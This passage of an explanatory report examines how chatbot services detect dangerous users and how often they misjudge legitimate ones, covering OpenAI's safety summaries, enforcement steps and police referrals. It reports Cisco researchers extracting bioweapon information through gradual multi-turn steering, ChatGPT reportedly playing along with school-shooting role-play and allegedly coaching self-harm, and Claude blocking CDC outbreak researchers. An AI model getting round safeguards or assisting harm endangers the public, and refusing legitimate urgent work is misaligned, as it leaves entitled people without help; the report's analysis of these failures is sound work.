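The measured rate may also be too low for the people most likely to persist. Corll took the harmless conversations from WildChat and kept only those in which every message was marked non-toxic. According to Kireyev, the public version of WildChat already leaves out content flagged by a moderation system. Kireyev also found that most of the safety-trained models refused more often as the moderation score rose, and that GPT-4 Turbo refused 42% of first messages in the tenth with the highest scores. Filtering by toxicity therefore removes many of the conversations in which a legitimate user is most likely to be refused and ask again. The sample could be missing nurses asking about overdoses, novelists writing about abuse and researchers classifying hate speech.

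Even a small group like this could greatly increase false positives. In a made-up example, 2% of harmless sessions involve a sensitive subject, a mistaken refusal and several attempts to reword the request, and a detector flags half of them. If it also flags 1.2% of the other harmless sessions, its overall false positive rate is 2.2%. At one attack in 1,000 sessions, including this group lowers precision from 7% to 4%, and nearly half of the false flags come from that 2% of sessions.

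Measuring the real rate would require harmless conversations in which the chatbot refused and the user persisted. Researchers could look for them among the retries that Kireyev found, but someone would have to judge what each user wanted, often from very little text. They could also write such conversations, but it is hard to confirm that these would resemble real behaviour. For *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which users clarify their intent, annotators rated how natural 421 user messages were. In 82% of cases, a majority rated the message natural, but agreement between individual annotators was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06.

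## What deployed services report, and what individual cases show

A company that runs a chatbot has records that outside researchers lack, including each user's history and the outcomes of reviews and appeals. OpenAI has described in some detail what it does when a ChatGPT user shows signs of dangerous intent over several messages or conversations, but much less about how often it is wrong. Its measures mostly concern violence, self-harm and child abuse, and other companies may work quite differently.

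### Caution carried over from recent chats

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a measure that closely resembles an adaptive threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a summary on a small news site, if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused. An Italian account, TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, adds that this can affect seemingly harmless questions. For example, if a man has been writing about hurting a colleague and then asks how office alarms work, he may get a vaguer answer than someone without that history.

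OpenAI has said which requests the measure affects but has not defined the warning signs. The published accounts also do not specify how long a chat counts as recent or how a user the system has misjudged gets back to normal answers. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still working out how to recognise warning signs reliably and when to intervene.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. The signal is a recurring subject rather than a repeated request. For example, OpenAI plans to notify parents if it pauses a teenager's account for "repeatedly discussing violence". A teenager who spends a month writing a horror story also discusses violence repeatedly, without ever asking for forbidden help.

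Other limits in the same announcement do not depend on the user's history. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests violent intent. Because these limits apply regardless of intent, they do not involve mistaking persistence for bad intent. However, a historian of a massacre will get the same restricted answer as someone planning another one.

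OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks. It now refers help-page users to an article on why ChatGPT ended their conversation or suspended their account over concerns about violence, which suggests that those two measures are in use. The article's title does not mention the more cautious answers, and a user who received one might not notice.

### Notes from earlier conversations

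OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how ChatGPT uses some context from earlier chats through "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. It may then refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to support. The method covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

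The company tested these changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI does not give the starting levels. If the 50% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. It cannot have started above 67%, because the new rate would then exceed 100%.

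These results are closer to recall than to a false positive rate, because all the test conversations were meant to be dangerous. For everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for topics like recipes and homework, but it is little evidence about the nurse's case, because an earlier note could lead the model to refuse a question about overdoses like hers.

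The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, about one note in six could have received the lowest accuracy score. A mistaken note is worse than a mistaken score for one message because it can affect conversations on later days.

An earlier measure had much briefer effects. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a test in which the service sent sensitive or emotional messages to a model designed to handle them with more care. The system chose a model for each message separately, and any switch was temporary, so a false alarm would have affected only one answer. OpenAI may have changed this system since.

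Newer models also follow OpenAI's policies more often in long simulated conversations about self-harm. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's figures as roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, a conversation with 50 replies would still have a 39% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent.

### Warnings, suspensions and closed accounts

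In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it uses automated systems to look for possible violations across its services. These include classifiers, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Trained staff then assess a flagged conversation or account, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find that the user broke the rules.

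OpenAI does not report how many flags its reviewers dismiss, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers clear users whose flags all come from rewording one question.

OpenAI may begin with a warning for less serious violations. It lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the possible reasons for a warning, and says continued violations can lead to restrictions or permanent account closure. It does not explain when rewording a refused question counts as bypassing a filter. It tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure, and users can appeal warnings, suspensions and closures.

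The most explicit series of steps concerns child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026) announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people toward help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes the sequence. ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

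Reports differ on the details. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which relies on OpenAI's help pages, reports that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and does not specify a standard 24-hour period. It also reports that the measures cover personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not business or education workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps. A user who switches between these products could therefore face different rules.

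In an earlier statement, OpenAI said that it reported all instances of such material, including requests for it, to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and immediately banned the accounts. A warning followed by a short pause is milder, and it is unclear whether the new steps replace the immediate ban or apply to different cases.

None of OpenAI's descriptions gives a false positive rate for the measures in this table.

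| Measure | Signal | Span | Response | Notice and appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summaries | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | Earlier conversations, for a limited time | More careful answers | None described | Operating |
| Caution after warning signs | Signs of violence, not defined | Recent chats | Less information that could be misused | None described | Announced |
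| Ending chats over violence | Fixation on violence or on harming someone | One chat, or several for a pause | End of the chat, possible suspension | Email and appeal for a suspension | Apparently operating |
| Child-safety warnings | Requests for abuse material | One request, then repeated violations | Warning, possible suspension, later closure | Warning on screen; email and appeal for a suspension | Operating |
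| General enforcement | Automated flags, then human review | The account, and the user's other accounts | Warning, suspension or closure | Notice and appeal | Operating |

OpenAI does not describe notifying users about its mildest responses. A user who gets a vaguer answer because of last week's chat loses less than one who loses an account, but has no decision to appeal. OpenAI's statements show that it uses the history of a conversation or account, but it does not say that it uses the particular signals in the experiments, such as near-identical wording, the number of refusals or the slope of risk scores.

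The November announcement included error figures for a new image classifier. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be correct. At one partner company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures concern single images. A reviewer can usually check what an image shows but has no comparable way to check what a user meant by asking a question three times.

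### Requests that services answered

Individual cases can show that a failure happened, and sometimes how, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody hears about the conversations in which the same system worked. News coverage is also uneven, because a missed warning before a killing leads to lawsuits and leaked records, while most people who are mistakenly refused probably give up.

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports on tests by researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company. The researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. No model resisted completely, and the highest success rate was 88%.

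The tests show that safeguards that operate during a conversation can fail when a user moves gradually toward harmful requests over a few turns. They do not show whether the companies' other systems would have flagged the accounts afterwards, which would be too late to withhold those answers but might prevent further ones. A detector that flagged the Cisco researchers would have correctly identified their requests as harmful, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that they intended harm.

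Constantin also reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade the previous summer, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Readers cannot tell from the number of users how many were students, crime novelists or worried parents.

### Warnings that people did not act on

Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, automated detection worked but the later steps failed. Harrison Dupré recounts the case in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, drawing partly on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. In June 2025, OpenAI's tools flagged an account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders closed the account instead, but the user opened another and continued. In February 2026, the user killed eight people.

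A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision. Linking the new account to the old one might have helped, and OpenAI now says it bans a user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits alleging negligence and wrongful death, among other things. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, OpenAI says it would refer the same account to the police today, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

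Mint, again citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and decide when to contact the police. In one, a teenager in Texas had reportedly spent hours at a time role-playing a shooting at his own school. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as its employees know, he has not committed any violence. Staff had seen a similarly alarming history in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the user described violence over several days and is known to have killed people.

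In the Texas case, ChatGPT reportedly played along instead of refusing, so a detector that looks for requests repeated after a refusal would have found nothing. Such a detector works only if the chatbot recognises the danger and refuses.

The sequence of questions can also matter when the last one is ordinary. Harrison Dupré describes chat logs obtained by the news site *The Florida Phoenix* in the case of a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The man had allegedly discussed mass violence with ChatGPT and asked whether a shooting at the university would make the news. His last message before the attack was a basic question about operating his gun. Many gun owners could ask the same question, so any reason to withhold the answer had to come from the earlier messages. Florida has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role.

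OpenAI has since become much more willing to call the police. It used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint, but it reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate more than 25 times as high. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI didn't break down the referrals by outcome, so the increase could reflect more real threats found, more mistaken referrals or both.

Alerts to parents have also failed in an outside test. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. They received no alerts. The result may not apply to a teenager with months of chat history, but it shows that explicit statements did not always trigger an alert, even though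 detecting them did not require recognising a gradual change. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* summarises the institute's finding as alerts that often came late or not at all.

Several larger claims are still before the courts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

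### Blocked researchers and a closed newsroom account

Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. This is the clearest reported case of obstruction of legitimate work. Outbreak investigators have an urgent reason to ask detailed questions about a pathogen and to ask again if the chatbot refuses.

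But the available account does not establish whether Claude reacted to one message or to several, or whether rewording made things worse, so the case is not evidence that a persistence detector made a mistake. Claude's reaction may have followed from Anthropic's strict policy on biological weapons, under which the company accepts some refusals of legitimate researchers.

RedState's *So It Begins* (2026), an article in a partisan outlet, reports that OpenAI closed the paid account of Real America's Voice, a conservative television network, for "election interference". The network says OpenAI gave it no earlier warning and did not say which activity had led to the closure. Its staff had used ChatGPT for research, graphics and programming. OpenAI restored the account, called the closure a mistake and apologised.

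Nobody outside the company knows what triggered the closure. Nothing in the report connects it with repetition, though a newsroom would naturally ask about elections repeatedly. The case shows that a serious penalty can come without the gradual steps OpenAI describes. On its help page, the company promises a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations.

The email named a rule but not the messages that had supposedly broken it. This makes an appeal difficult to write, because OpenAI asks people who appeal a warning or closure to explain why it was a mistake. Users who receive a child-safety warning have a similar difficulty. According to Business Today, ChatGPT hides the flagged conversation from their history, so they cannot reread it.

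### The price of remembering

A system that takes earlier messages into account has to keep them, or at least notes about them. OpenAI keeps safety summaries for a limited time, though it does not say how long, and does not use them for general personalisation. Reviewers have restricted access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. Parents with linked accounts cannot read their teenager's conversations, and an alert contains only what they need to support the teenager's safety.

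Keeping notes for only a short time protects privacy and helps users whom the system has misjudged, because mistaken notes eventually expire. But it also makes it easier for a patient attacker to wait until the notes are gone. OpenAI has published no comparison of retention periods, so it is hard to judge how much keeping a note for a month instead of a week improves safety.

Users lose the most privacy when information leaves the company. At the meeting Mint describes, members of the investigations team wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI also warned that too much enforcement could cause harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. A user whom the software wrongly flags may only be inconvenienced by a vaguer answer, but the police can come to their home if reviewers make the same mistake.

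Correcting an error can also require more personal data. OpenAI estimates from ChatGPT users' behaviour and other signals whether they are under 18, and restricts the service for those it classifies as minors. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's October announcement did not include the number of people wrongly placed in the teenage version.

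### Figures that could settle more

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The company has promised to include anonymised examples and relevant data. The number of chats ended and accounts paused would show how widely OpenAI uses these measures, but not how often it uses them correctly.

Successful appeals would help only a little in estimating how many pauses were mistaken. Suppose OpenAI paused 10,000 accounts, 500 users appealed and 300 of them won. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of mistaken pauses could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, because nobody examined the other 9,500 cases. Independent reviewers could narrow that range by checking a random sample of all the pauses.

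Missed cases are harder to count because they are among the accounts the system never flagged. If one unflagged account in 10,000 belonged to someone planning harm, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one such person on average. To look for that person, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of thousands of people they had no reason to suspect.
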